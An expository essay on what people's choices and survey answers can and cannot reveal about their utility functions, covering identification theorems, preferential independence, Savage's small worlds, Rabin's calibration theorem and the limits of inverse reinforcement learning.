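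Someone who chooses A over B might like both equally, so a person who is indifferent between all options could have given any answers. To exclude such people, Chambers and colleagues require that whenever one option is at least as good as another, a tiny change to the two options can make the first strictly better.

The other condition is that the set of candidate preferences must be closed, meaning that if a series of candidates approaches a limit, the limit is also a candidate. This rules out odd preferences that fit the answers but differ from the person's true preference on options the analyst hasn't asked about. Suppose the options are the numbers from 0 to 1, and the person always prefers the larger number. The analyst has asked many questions, but none about 0 itself. One hypothesis that fits all the answers is that the person prefers larger numbers except very close to 0, where utility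 rises again until 0 is as good as 1. More questions confine this exception to numbers closer to 0 but never eliminate it. Whatever the person's true preference is, there are rivals like this that fit every answer so far, yet approach total indifference as the number of questions grows. Total indifference is not an allowed candidate, so a closed set cannot contain a series of rivals that approaches it.

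One way to get a suitable set is to use a direction of improvement that everyone agrees on. Suppose we know that everyone prefers a job with more pay and more holiday to a job with less of both. If a worker then chooses $44,000 with 24 days over $41,000 with 30 days, we can infer that they prefer any job that beats the chosen job on both counts to any job that falls short of the rejected one on both. A single answer therefore answers many questions we haven't asked. The assumption also rules out the odd hypothesis about numbers near 0, which implies that less is sometimes better.

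### From the right preference to the right utility

An analyst who knows someone's preferences perfectly can still infer the wrong utility function, as Chambers, Echenique and Lambert showed in *Recovering Utility* (2023). Choices may not be enough to recover a utility function even if it is unique apart from its zero and unit, though decision theorists often argue that they are. The following example, a small version of the one in *Recovering Utility*, shows why.

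Suppose three prizes have true utilities of 0, 0.5 and 1, and the analyst fixes the unit by requiring the squares of the three utilities to sum to 1. The values −0.092, 0.408 and 0.908 meet this requirement, and so do 0.572, 0.577 and 0.582. Both sets represent the person's preferences exactly, because the middle prize is still halfway between the others. Functions with even smaller gaps between the prizes can also be correct, but as the gaps shrink toward zero, all three utilities approach 0.577, and equal utilities would represent a person who doesn't care which prize they get.

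The problem goes away when the outcomes are sums of money. Everyone prefers more money, so the analyst can set the utility of the smallest sum to 0 and that of the largest to 1 for every respondent. Chambers and colleagues prove that, with this scaling, the estimated utilities converge to the true ones if the estimated preferences do. This holds for expected utility and for several more general theories of choice under uncertainty. For expected utility, the method also recovers people's beliefs about how likely uncertain events are.

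The argument that noisy answers lead to the right utilities relies on a stronger assumption, that the chance of choosing the preferred option always stays above some fixed level higher than 50%. The Bradley-Terry model violates this assumption because its choice probabilities approach 50% as two options become equally good.

The proof also guarantees a rate at which the errors shrink, provided the set of candidate preferences is not too complex. Suppose there are two goods, and the person's choice between two bundles never changes when both bundles double in size. Halving the guaranteed error then takes 256 times as many answers. With five goods, it takes about a million times as many. Estimates may improve much faster in practice, but these figures help explain why analysts accept the risks of an additive or Bradley-Terry model, which needs far fewer answers.

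### Whether moral values have an agreed direction

For some moral values, nearly everyone seems to agree whether more or less is better. Other things being equal, people prefer fewer deaths and less pain, though someone who believes in retribution may want a murderer to suffer. People who value equality disagree about whether making the rich poorer is an improvement when nobody else gains. People also differ on adventure, one of the goods in the parlour game, because some dislike it.

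An analyst could ask each respondent which direction is better for them, and correct replies would serve the same purpose as an agreed direction. But a reply might be wrong, whereas the analyst knows without asking that more money is better.

In their earlier paper, Chambers and colleagues show that a common direction is unnecessary if the list of prizes is fixed and the person maximises expected utility and is not indifferent to everything. They require the utilities to sum to 0 and their squares to sum to 1. This prevents the drift towards indifference, because equal utilities that sum to 0 must all be 0, and then their squares can't sum to 1.

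The prizes in the lotteries could be moral outcomes, and the lotteries need not cover the full range of probabilities. An analyst could therefore learn how someone values a catastrophe from lotteries in which it is always unlikely. However, every outcome on the list has to appear in the lotteries, and the person has to satisfy the independence axiom, which many people violate when they answer Allais's questions.

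### What perfect data leave open

Even if the analyst knows exactly what a person would choose between any two lotteries, the zero point of the person's utility function is still arbitrary. The analyst can therefore tell from the utilities that one life is better than another for that person, but not whether either is good. Someone who finds every option excellent can have the same utility function as someone who finds them all dreadful.

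The same gap prevents comparisons between people. *Decision Theory* describes two people who both rank Cardiff above Bangkok above Amsterdam and find Bangkok as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff. One would be delighted to go to Cardiff, while the other dislikes all three cities but Cardiff least. Their answers are identical, so no question about their own choices between holidays or lotteries could reveal the difference.

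People's answers don't determine how their utility scales compare, so adding utilities across people requires a further assumption. Suppose Ann prefers plan X to plan Y by 0.3 on her scale, and Ben prefers Y to X by 0.2 on his. The total favours X. Doubling all of Ben's utilities fits his answers just as well, but then the total favours Y. A common convention sets each person's worst outcome to 0 and their best to 1. This treats everyone's range as equally important, which is a judgement about fairness that Ann's and Ben's answers can't support.

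## Whether one domain can be measured apart from the rest

Answers about one domain hold in all circumstances only if preferences in that domain are separable, meaning that they don't depend on anything outside it. Perfect answers about holiday destinations would tell an analyst how much a person values Cardiff relative to Bangkok, but those answers might no longer be true if the person broke a leg.

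### When outside circumstances do not matter

Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa set out this condition in *Decisions with Multiple Objectives* (1976), a textbook of decision analysis, and called it preferential independence. Let Y stand for the attributes that the questions cover, such as pay and holiday, and Z for everything else the person cares about. As Deutsch and Malmborg (1982) restate the definition, Y is preferentially independent of Z if

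(y′, z′) ≽ (y″, z′) implies (y′, z) ≽ (y″, z) for all y′, y″ and z,

where ≽ means "is at least as good as". If a worker prefers one package of pay and holiday to another in their present circumstances, z′, they must also prefer it in any other circumstances, z.

It is easy to imagine someone who breaks this condition. Take a railway worker whose utility is

ln(pay) + 0.006 × h × d,

where d is the number of days of holiday and h is the worker's health, from 0 (too ill to enjoy any time off) to 1. Six extra days add 0.036h, and 2.6% more pay adds ln(1.026), or about 0.026. In full health, the worker takes the holiday. If h falls below about 0.71, they take the money. This worker is perfectly consistent, but no utility function for pay and holiday alone can describe both choices. A survey that never mentions health gets an answer that is right for the worker's health on the day.

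Another worker might want more time off when ill, to rest. The analyst can't tell which way the preference will shift without asking.

Questions about gambles require a stronger condition. Keeney (1976), in *Utility Independence Properties on Overlapping Attributes*, calls Y utility independent of Z if the person's preferences between lotteries over Y never depend on Z. The utility function then has the form

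u(y, z) = f(z) + g(z) × u(y, z′), with g(z) greater than zero.

A change in outside circumstances can shift the scale for Y or stretch it, but can't bend it. This requirement is stronger than preferential independence. Most people prefer more money whatever else is happening, so money by itself is preferentially independent. But someone who has $10,000 and urgently needs a $20,000 operation might stake everything on a coin flip that they would refuse in good health. *The Foundations of Statistics* (Savage, 1972) describes a similar exception that Daniel Bernoulli admitted in the eighteenth century, in which a fairly small sum might be precious to a rich prisoner who needed it to complete a ransom.

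An analyst can test for independence by repeating a question under different circumstances. The worker might choose between pay and holiday as things are now, then while imagining a bad back, then while imagining that their partner has lost a job. Nobody could test every combination, but a theorem of Keeney's reduces the number of tests needed. If two overlapping groups of attributes are each utility independent of everything else, and neither group contains the other, their union and their overlap are also utility independent. If the test succeeds for pay and holiday together, and for holiday and travel time together, the analyst doesn't need to test all three as a group.

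When a test fails, the analyst can sometimes redraw the groups. Deutsch and Malmborg give an example with eight attributes, in which attribute 1 interacts with 3 and 5, 2 with 3, 4 with 5, and 6 with 7. Grouping the attributes so that those that interact are together produces one group of five, one of two and one attribute alone. But respondents would then have to judge options that differ in five ways at once. They therefore let the groups overlap, valuing attributes 1, 2 and 3 together, and 1, 4 and 5 together, then subtracting the value of attribute 1 because the sum counts it twice. This requires value scales on which differences are meaningful, both for the groups and for single attributes.

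Keeney (1981), in *Analysis of Preference Dependencies Among Objectives*, recommends finding out why the preferences interact, then splitting the attributes or replacing them with others that interact less. For the railway worker, the analyst could replace "days of holiday" with "days of holiday in good enough health to enjoy them". That removes the interaction, but the analyst now has to predict the worker's health.

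### Joining two scales

Even when two domains are separable, measuring each one perfectly doesn't tell us how they compare. Suppose a person's overall utility is

U = k × health + (1 − k) × wealth,

where each score runs from 0 to 1. The number k determines how much the whole health scale counts relative to the whole wealth scale. Here is how two options compare for two values of k:

| Option | Utility if k = 0.2 | Utility if k = 0.8 |
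|---|---|---|
| Health 0.9, wealth 0.3 | 0.42 | 0.78 |
| Health 0.4, wealth 0.7 | 0.64 | 0.46 |

The person chooses the wealthier option if k is 0.2 and the healthier one if k is 0.8. But their answers to questions about health alone are the same in both cases, because the wealth term is equal on both sides and cancels out. The same is true of questions about wealth alone and of gambles within either domain, so the analyst cannot learn anything about k from these answers, however many there are.

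One question that spans the domains can determine k. The analyst could ask what chance of having the best health and wealth, rather than the worst of both, would be as good as having the best health and the worst wealth for certain. The certain option has a utility of k, so the answer is k. The analyst could also use matching. If the two options in the table were equally good, then 0.5k would equal 0.4(1 − k), and k would be 4/9, or about 0.44.

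An error in this one answer affects every later comparison between health and wealth. An analyst who knows only that k is between 0.4 and 0.5 can't tell which option in the table the person prefers, even with precise measurements of the two separate scales. The analyst would be wise to ask several questions that span the domains and check that the answers imply similar values of k.

The value of k also depends on where the scales start and end. Say k is 0.8 when the worst health on the scale is close to death. If the analyst drops the bottom half of the health scale, the remaining half is worth 0.4 and the wealth scale is still worth 0.2, so k becomes 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. Health now looks twice as important as wealth instead of four times, though the person's preferences haven't changed. So asking people how important health is, without saying which change in health, can't replace a trade-off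 question.

An analyst can't infer k from inconsistencies in people's answers either, because the noise that sets the unit of a Bradley-Terry scale can differ between domains. People may answer questions about pay, which they receive every month, more consistently than questions about illnesses they have never had. An analyst who assumed the two units were equal would then overestimate how much pay matters.

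Overall utility may not be a sum of the two scores. The additive formula implies that a person is indifferent between two coin flips. The first gives either the best health and wealth or the worst of both. The second gives either the best health with the worst wealth or the worst health with the best wealth. Both have an average utility of 0.5, whatever k is. But someone who dreads getting the worst of both may prefer the second, which always gives them the best of one.

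A formula with an extra term can represent someone who prefers the second coin flip:

U = 0.6 × health + 0.6 × wealth − 0.2 × health × wealth.

The first coin flip still averages 0.5, but the second now averages 0.6. Moving from the worst health to the best is worth 0.6 to this person when they are poor and 0.4 when they are rich. Their preferences within health are still separable, since wealth only stretches or shrinks the health scale. But the exchange rate between health and wealth depends on how much of each they have, and the analyst needs at least two questions that span both domains instead of one.

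### Savage's small worlds

In the theory Savage first published in 1954, an ideal person considers every possible state of the world and then makes a single decision about how to live. Savage thought attempting this in practice would be "utterly ridiculous", because people can't even plan a picnic that way. Instead, they divide life into limited problems, which he called small worlds.

A small world leaves out distinctions. If someone cares only about the one brown egg in a box of a dozen, "the brown egg is rotten" completely describes their small world, even though there are 2,048 possible combinations of good and rotten among the other eleven eggs.

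Outcomes leave things out in the same way. In Savage's main example, Jones can buy a sedan for $1,000, buy a convertible for $1,000, or keep the money. Each of these outcomes is a gamble over what happens next, even though it looks definite, so its utility depends on Jones's beliefs as well as his values. The convertible is a good choice only if he gets the long holiday somewhere warm that he is hoping for. He will need the cash if someone in his family falls ill, and he will be glad to have spent it if prices soar.

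Suppose the convertible is worth 3 to Jones if he gets the holiday and 1 if he doesn't, and the sedan is worth 1.5 either way. If he thinks the holiday has a 50% chance, the convertible is worth 2 on average and he prefers it. If the chance falls to 20%, the convertible is worth only 1.4 and he prefers the sedan. His tastes haven't changed, but an analyst who had recorded his first choice as a fact about his tastes would now predict the wrong car. Health questions have the same problem. When someone gives life with severe pain a utility of 0.7, the figure depends partly on their guesses about whether they could keep working and whether treatments will improve.

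Savage proved that if a person's preferences in the small world satisfy his axioms, these averages are valid utilities there. But the probabilities an analyst infers from bets may still be wrong. Suppose the holiday has a 50% chance. A bet that pays Jones the convertible if he gets the holiday, and nothing otherwise, is then worth 1.5 to him, while a bet that pays him the convertible only if he doesn't get the holiday is worth 0.5. An analyst who assumed the car was worth the same with or without the holiday would conclude from this 3-to-1 ratio that Jones thinks the holiday has a 75% chance.

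Offering the sedan instead would expose the mistake, because Jones would find the two bets equally good, which implies a probability of 50%. But if every prize were worth three times as much with the holiday, all the bets would imply 75%, and no question inside the small world could reveal the error. The 75% figure would predict Jones's choices between these bets, but it would be wrong as a measure of how likely he thinks the holiday is.

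Savage's example of a safe case is a lottery with numbered tickets drawn from a drum. A car is normally worth the same to Jones whichever number comes up. The standard gamble is similar if respondents treat the stated chances as unrelated to the rest of their lives. Savage thought there was little risk of being deceived by a faulty small world, but he could not find a practical test for one and called this "ground for caution".

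Binmore (2017) argues in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that many economists have forgotten this caution. On his reading, Savage's axioms describe people who have already imagined every piece of information they might receive, noticed where their snap judgements conflict, and revised them until they are consistent. Savage did something like this after giving inconsistent answers to Allais's questions, but nobody can do it for a world whose possibilities they can't list. Binmore compares the mistake to assuming the earth is flat. The angles of a triangle drawn in a field add up to almost exactly 180°, and no measurement in the field would show that the angles of a triangle covering a large part of the globe add up to much more.

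Binmore is mainly concerned with probabilities, but the same difficulty applies to utilities. Someone who has never considered how chronic pain might affect their marriage may change their valuation once they consider it. Unlike Jones, who changed his mind because a possibility he knew about became less likely, this person is responding to a possibility they had missed, so even a complete record of their earlier beliefs would not have helped the analyst predict the change.

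This hardly affects some problems. *Are rational actor models rational outside small worlds* gives the example of a manufacturer that wants to use as little tin as possible for a can holding 12 ounces of soup. Geometry gives the answer, and no new information about the world will change it. By contrast, a company designing a flight control system has to allow for operating conditions that nobody can fully specify.

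Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, goes further than Binmore, arguing that people construct their small worlds, and construct their preferences as they think about them. On this view, an expected utility analysis is an argument by analogy that compares a decision to a gambler's choice in a pure game of chance. The analogy may be convincing for some decisions and poor for others. If Shafer is right, two analysts who frame a problem differently might lead the same person to different utilities, and there would be no pre-existing true value for either to have missed.

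Savage admitted he had no general rule for choosing a small world, but he observed that people have a lot of practice at it and mostly agree. That agreement is useful when several people have to decide together. It is weaker evidence that the resulting utilities will hold elsewhere, because people who agree to leave something out can all be wrong about whether it matters.

### From small stakes to large ones

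A domain can also be too narrow because it covers only a small range of a single good. Almost any smooth utility function is close to a straight line over sums that barely change a person's wealth, an observation Savage credits to Bernoulli. Someone who maximises the expected utility of their wealth should therefore judge small bets almost entirely by their average winnings, so their answers about small bets reveal little about how the function curves over larger sums.

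Bernoulli suggested that utility is the logarithm of wealth. Savage thought this reasonable over a moderate range, but not over an extreme one. He found it "preposterous" that someone worth $1 million, including their future earnings, would be indifferent between keeping it and flipping a coin to end up with either $10,000 or $100 million. Logarithmic utility implies this indifference because each outcome is a hundredfold change.

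In 2000, the economist Matthew Rabin proved a theorem that shows how badly such extrapolation can go wrong. It applies to someone who maximises the expected utility of their total wealth and for whom an extra dollar is never worth more when they are richer. If they would refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 however rich or poor they were, they would also refuse an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining any sum, even a billion dollars.

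To see why, let r be the utility they would lose if they lost $100. They refuse the bet, so gaining $110 must be worth at most r. They would also refuse it if they were already $110 richer, so a second $110 is worth at most as much as the last $100 of the first $110. Those $100 are worth at most 10/11 of r, because the later dollars are worth no more than the earlier ones. Each further $110 is likewise worth at most 10/11 of the one before. The utility of any prize, however large, is therefore at most

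r × (1 + 10/11 + (10/11)² + ...) = 11r.

Similar reasoning shows that the first $200 they lose costs them at least 2r, and that each further $200 costs at least 1.1 times as much as the $200 before. Losing $1,000 then costs at least

2r × (1 + 1.1 + 1.1² + 1.1³ + 1.1⁴) ≈ 12.2r,

which no prize can make up for.

Hardly anyone would refuse to risk $1,000 for an even chance of a billion dollars, so something in the description must be wrong. One possible error is the assumption that the person would refuse the small bet at every level of wealth. Someone with logarithmic utility would refuse it only if their total wealth was below $1,100. Dropping the assumption avoids the absurd conclusion but leaves unexplained why much richer people also turn down such bets.

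Rabin's own view was that people dislike losses more than they like equal gains. Someone who judges changes from their present position, and counts each dollar lost twice as much as a dollar gained, will refuse an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 at any level of wealth, because the loss counts as much as a $200 gain. But they will accept an even chance of losing $1,000 or gaining $2,500. The theorem is therefore an objection to expected utility over total wealth, not to asking people about bets, and answers about $100 are still good evidence of how people treat $100.

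Still, an analyst who had asked only about $100 bets couldn't tell which of the two explanations was right, although they make opposite predictions about the $2,500 bet. The analyst has to ask about large sums to learn how someone treats them.

### Why "all else equal" is hard to obey

Surveys often try to isolate a domain by telling respondents that everything else is the same, as Maestas and colleagues did when they asked workers about imaginary jobs. This instruction is enough only if preferences in the domain are separable. A worker whose enjoyment of holidays depends on their health can't answer properly without knowing how good their health is, even if they are told it is the same under both options.

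Respondents also have to suppress inferences that are useful in ordinary life. If a job offers unusually high pay and 40 days of holiday, a sensible applicant wonders what is wrong with it. The analyst may tell respondents that the work is no harder than elsewhere, but those who don't quite believe this will undervalue the holiday, and the analyst will mistake their suspicion for a lack of interest in time off.

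Taken literally, an instruction to hold everything else fixed can remove the reason for wanting something. Savage points out that winning a cash prize means gaining a choice of things to buy. If everything else in the winner's life stayed the same, they could never spend the money, and it would be worth very little to them. Respondents understand that they should let some consequences vary and hold others fixed, but survey designers rarely specify which. One person may imagine using a pay rise to move house, while another imagines staying in the same house and saving the money.

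The same is true of ordinary goods. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that someone's preference between a batch of wood and a crate of bricks will depend on whether they want to keep warm, build a shelter or make a sculpture. Two people with identical values could give opposite answers because they have different projects in mind.

A more detailed question can help isolate one domain. The analyst might specify that the respondent's health stays as it is today, that both employers are equally secure, and that the respondent may spend the extra pay however they like. Each addition makes the question longer and the situation harder to imagine. The answer also applies only to the circumstances described, unless the analyst repeats the question with other circumstances and gets the same answer.

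### The case for a limited domain

Despite these problems, one good reason to limit the questions is the number of combinations. A job described by four attributes with five levels each can take 625 forms. Combined with the 3,125 states of health in the earlier example, these make almost two million combinations. If the two domains are separable, the analyst can study jobs and states of health separately, then ask a few questions to join the scales. Additive scales within each domain reduce the work further.

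People are also more likely to have experience with trade-offs within a domain than across domains. A worker who has taken jobs before has weighed pay against travel time, and a patient with arthritis has weighed pain relief against drowsiness. Few people have had to say how much travel time would be as bad as a given amount of joint pain. This fits the earlier one-person trial, whose author could usually compare things within one area of life but not across areas.

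Many decisions involve only one domain. A doctor choosing between two painkillers that cost the same and are equally convenient needs to know how the patient weighs pain against drowsiness, but not what either is worth in money. The value of k therefore doesn't affect the choice. The patient's wealth matters only if it changes that trade-off.

Decision analysts often set a domain's boundaries by starting from the decision to be made. *Examining Corporate Policy Using Multiattribute Utility Analysis* (Keeney, 1975) looked at the decisions of the firm Woodward-Clyde Consultants and assessed a utility function with ten attributes for its members. *Energy Policy and Value Tradeoffs* (Keeney, 1975) used eleven attributes, including deaths, sulphur dioxide pollution, radioactive waste and the amount of electricity generated. Deaths and electricity are very different, but a government choosing between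 power stations is trading one for the other, so measuring them separately would have left out the comparison that the decision depends on.

To set the boundaries this way, the analyst must predict what the options will affect, and the prediction can be wrong. If one of the painkillers turns out to cost $5,000 a year or require a weekly trip to a clinic, the patient's answers about pain and drowsiness are no longer enough to choose between them. A rule for allocating donated organs raises a further difficulty, because people may care whether the whole rule is fair as well as which patient it favours in each case. Leaving something out is riskier when an AI system optimises a utility function fitted to one domain, because the system may find options that score well there by sacrificing something nobody asked about.

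## Inferring values when the person makes mistakes

The errors considered so far have mostly been random, but people also make systematic mistakes. For example, they put off saving for retirement, or pay more for something after seeing an unrelated large number. An analyst who assumes every choice reflects what a person wants will mistake these errors for preferences. To avoid this, the analyst has to use the same behaviour to infer both what the person wants and how they go wrong in pursuing it.

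Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that behaviour alone cannot settle both questions. Their subject is inverse reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning that infers goals from behaviour. It represents a person's goals as a reward function, which plays the role of a utility function and gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner is whatever turns those goals into behaviour, including habits, biases and mistakes. If R is the reward function, p the planner and π what the person would do in every situation, then

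p(R) = π.

The analyst can observe only π.

### Three explanations of one habit

Suppose someone picks tea over coffee every morning. At least three combinations of planner and reward function would produce this behaviour:

| Planner | Value of tea | Value of coffee | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picks the drink the person values more | 1 | 0 | Tea |
| Picks the drink the person values less | 0 | 1 | Tea |
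| Picks tea out of habit, whatever its value | 0 | 0 | Tea |

Watching a person for longer doesn't help separate their values from their mistakes. Someone who would pay 50 cents to swap a coffee for a tea could be a competent tea lover, a coffee lover who always acts against their own wishes, or someone with a habit of paying for tea.

Armstrong and Mindermann's first theorem generalises the example by showing that, for any behaviour π and any reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. The proof is to choose the planner that produces π whatever the reward function is. This planner may be absurd, but nothing in the behaviour rules it out, even if the analyst knows what the person would do in every situation. The earlier theorems assumed that people choose what they prefer, so perfect data determined everything about the utility function except its zero and unit. Without that assumption,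 perfect data doesn't even determine whether the person prefers tea or coffee.

An assistant acting on the person's behalf could therefore serve them very badly. A plan's regret is how far it falls short of the best available plan, measured by the person's true reward function. Armstrong and Mindermann apply a result by Tom Everitt and colleagues, which shows that whatever plan the assistant follows, there is a reward function for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible.

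To see why, take the reward function on which plans differ most, and suppose its best plan scores 100 and its worst 0. An assistant whose plan scores 70 has a regret of 30. If the person's values are the exact reverse, that plan scores 30 and its regret is 70. The two regrets add up to 100 for any plan, so at least one of them must be 50 or more. This is a worst case, and neither the proof nor the person's behaviour shows how likely reversed values are.

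### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann test this approach by measuring an explanation's complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

A preference for simplicity favours the three absurd kinds of explanation in the table over a realistic one. A planner and a reward function together generate the person's behaviour, so a program that describes the pair can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour itself. The absurd explanations all come close to this minimum because each needs only a copy of the behaviour and a short instruction, such as "do this whatever the rewards are" or "give a reward of 1 for doing this". A realistic explanation also has to specify, for example, how far an irrelevant number raises the price someone will pay, and why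 the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine.

Preferring simpler explanations also fails to separate a person's values from their opposite. If we reverse the sign of every reward in the realistic explanation, and the planner reverses the signs again before acting, the behaviour is the same and the program is barely longer.

These results depend on the programming language, since someone could design a language in which the right explanation had the shortest code. They hold for languages that can express operations like reversing a sign with little code, as ordinary ones can. Armstrong and Mindermann only conjecture that realistic explanations are more complex than absurd ones. As support, they point to the number of human biases and the long failure to find a simple theory of them. Even if the conjecture is false, the reversed explanation is about as simple as the realistic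 one.

### Answers are behaviour too

Asking people what they want does not avoid the problem, because answers, like other behavior, depend on more than what people value. Suppose a railway worker says in a survey that six extra days of holiday would be as good as a 4% pay rise. The worker may actually value the holiday that much, or may value it at 2% and exaggerate because they expect the union to use the survey in negotiations. They may also have never thought about it and named the last pay rise they remember.

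An analyst who writes down 4% assumes that the worker reports what they believe they value and that this belief is correct. In Armstrong and Mindermann's terms, this assumption fixes the planner for one kind of behaviour. The answers then determine the utility function as far as the earlier theorems allow.

The assumption also helps the analyst interpret the person's other behavior. Suppose a smoker says they would pay $2,000 to be rid of the habit, but buys cigarettes every day. If the statement is sincere and informed, the purchases are evidence of weak self-control, and the analyst can begin to measure it. Without the assumption, the analyst could just as consistently conclude that the smoker loves smoking and lies about it to sound respectable.

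It is often reasonable to assume that people's answers reflect what they want. When an answer affects what people get, they usually do better by describing their wishes accurately than by describing them at random. People also learn what their friends and families want by taking their answers at face value, and this mostly works. An analyst who rejects the assumption needs a replacement, which will often be harder to believe. The analyst can still make exceptions for embarrassing questions, negotiations, and illnesses the respondent has never had.

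The "informed" half is weaker. In an online discussion of value learning, one participant said that trusting what people say about how they want their lives to go was a better theory of human error than most, but that people who say they want no AI system to influence their values might be better off letting one argue with them. Another participant replied that they wanted protection from such influence only because they didn't know how to let an AI system argue with them safely. Their stated wish depended on a belief about AI and could change with it.

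### Where the missing assumptions might come from

One reply to the theorem is that people largely agree on which acts are mistakes. When a chess player leaves their queen undefended, nearly everyone sees a blunder rather than a wish to lose. Armstrong and Mindermann accept this, and conclude that people must share assumptions about one another that they did not learn from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions and think that if designers built a few of the right ones into a system, it could infer the rest from data.

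People agree less about what counts as a mistake in harder cases. Armstrong and Mindermann cite 1974 work by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, who found that people disagreed about which answers to Allais's questions were rational. They also cite a 1984 comparison in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A designer who builds in "what everyone regards as a mistake" will sometimes have to choose whose judgement to use.

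Analysts can also model biases explicitly, but they first have to decide what counts as a bias. The person who refuses an even chance of losing $100 or gaining $110 because they count losses double may be overreacting to the thought of losing, and would be glad afterwards if an adviser had talked them into the bet. Or losing may really hurt them twice as much, in which case they are right to refuse. The double weight belongs to the planner in the first case and to the reward function in the second, but the person accepts and refuses the same bets in both.

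Economists face a version of this problem when someone saves nothing, because that person may care little about the future or may expect to die young. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recounts proofs that choices do not determine a person's preferences, beliefs and patience together without further assumptions. A common one is that people's beliefs about the future are accurate, which the paper describes as strong.

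An observer can also mistake a bias for a fact about the world. Suppose someone chooses repeatedly between two fishing spots that succeed on 60% and 20% of trips. They recognise every success but misremember half of their failures as successes, so the spots seem to succeed 80% and 60% of the time. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026) prove in *From Observation to Intervention* that, in their model, this person behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose spots really succeed at those higher rates. An observer who sees only the person's choices can do no better than guess whether they are biased.

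Biechy and colleagues also show that experiments can sometimes reveal biases that observation alone cannot. Someone with confirmation bias is more likely to dismiss a failure the more confident they already are. If an observer makes a confident person's favourite option fail many times in a row, an unbiased person will give up on it and a biased one will keep choosing it. The observer can calculate in advance how many failures are needed. But the test does not detect every bias, because a person who only overlooks some successes reacts to forced failures just as an unbiased person would. The method also requires the observer to know what form the bias would take, and to give people bad results on purpose.

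A gentler intervention is to show respondents where their answers conflict and ask them to resolve the conflict, as Savage did with his own answers to Allais's questions. When Slovic and Tversky argued for one of the answers, some of their participants changed their minds. The revised answers are also behaviour, and they are hard to interpret because the participants may have seen a mistake or given in to a confident experimenter. An analyst could check by giving other participants the opposite argument. If both groups settle on the same answers, those answers are better evidence of what people would endorse on reflection. If each group moves towards the argument it heard, the revisions are better evidence of the arguments' persuasive effect than of the participants' values.

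### How accurate the model of mistakes must be

Any planner an analyst assumes will be at least slightly wrong. In *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Skalse and Abate (2024) find that a slightly wrong planner can lead to a slightly wrong reward function or a badly wrong one, depending on the kind of error.

Some wrong assumptions about how a person makes decisions do little harm. The Boltzmann-rational planner, a common model, extends the Bradley-Terry idea to sequences of decisions by assuming that people choose an action more often the better its long-run results. If the analyst is wrong only about how random the person is, the inferred reward function still ranks every course of action correctly. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a summary of related results, describes a more general case in which an analyst who assumes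 this planner will still identify the best course of action, though perhaps not the right order of the others, as long as the person takes every action at least sometimes and takes the best ones most often.

Errors about patience are more dangerous. Suppose someone is just willing to give up 100 units of utility today for better health this year and every year afterwards. If each year counts 99% as much as the year before, the years add up to

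1 + 0.99 + 0.99² + ... = 100,

so better health must be worth 1 unit a year. If each year counts 98% as much, the sum is only 50 and better health must be worth 2 units a year. An error of one percentage point in the discount factor has doubled the inferred value of health.

Skalse and Abate prove that the damage can be much worse. They measure the distance between two reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank all courses of action the same way and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. If the assumed discount factor is wrong, however slightly, the distance between the inferred and true reward functions is not guaranteed to be below 0.5. The same is true if the analyst is slightly wrong about what the person's actions lead to.

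Large rewards can cancel out. A gain of 95 this year followed by a loss of 100 next year has no net value to someone with a discount factor of 0.95, because 95 − 0.95 × 100 = 0. The two still cancel if both are a million times larger. An analyst who assumes a factor of 0.951 would find a net loss of 0.1 in the small version and 100,000 in the large one. The larger error could outweigh everything else the person cares about.

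Few people are likely to have values containing huge amounts that cancel out, so typical errors may be far smaller than the theorem allows. According to the summary, restricting the possible reward functions changes the results little, but that analysis counts any error, however small, as a failure. Skalse and Abate also prove that tiny changes in behaviour can lead to large errors, but they note that their proof relies on people who are almost indifferent to everything. They cite 2021 experiments by Chan and colleagues in which wrong models of human error led to badly wrong reward functions, but better models reduced the damage. Improving the model of human error therefore seems worthwhile, even though it can't guarantee a good result.

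Mistakes in survey answers can also distort the inferred values. An example in *Attention Limited Reward Learning* has three items, A, B and C, with true values of 2, 1 and 0. B's advantage over C is obvious, but A's advantages take careful thought to notice. With 100 answers for each pair, A beats B 60 times, A beats C 60 times and B beats C 88 times. The majority picks the better item in every pair, but the Bradley-Terry model still ranks B first. When all pairs come up equally often, the model ranks items by their total wins, and B has 128 to A's 120.

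An analyst who checked the fit would notice that the first and last results imply A should beat C about 92 times, not 60. But the check would not show which comparisons people had found hard, so the analyst would not know how to correct the ranking.

Values are also harder to infer when people are still finding out what they like. According to *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026), knowing that someone eventually learns to act well is generally not enough to recover how they value the options they reject. Researchers can limit the error in the inferred values by assuming that the learner's mistakes are Boltzmann-rational. But a learner's mistakes would fit that model perfectly only if the learner already knew exactly how good each option was.

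*Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) takes the opposite approach of making people fit the model. Its experiments include training respondents and changing the question so that their answers follow the rule the learning system assumes. This could remove a source of error without a better theory of human behaviour, provided the training changes how people express their preferences and not the preferences themselves.

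### Armstrong's plan for building a utility function

We could also look at how people reach their decisions. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of Alice, who is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob is betting very confidently. Alice matches his bet. She may want to win money and believe the odds favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and believe his confidence means he has the better hand. Her action is the same either way, but if we could see whether she based her decision on the cards or on Bob's behaviour, we could tell what she wanted.

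Armstrong later proposed a research programme based on this idea, which he explains in the Future of Life Institute's podcast interview *Synthesizing a human's preferences into a utility function with Stuart Armstrong* (2019). Its building blocks are partial preferences, comparisons people make in their heads while ignoring most of the world. Someone who would rather see a film with a friend than alone has a partial preference about the film, the friend and themselves. Because the theorem rules out inferring preferences from behaviour alone, Armstrong looks for them in these mental comparisons. Treating the comparisons as the person's real preferences is still a normative assumption, which he makes deliberately.

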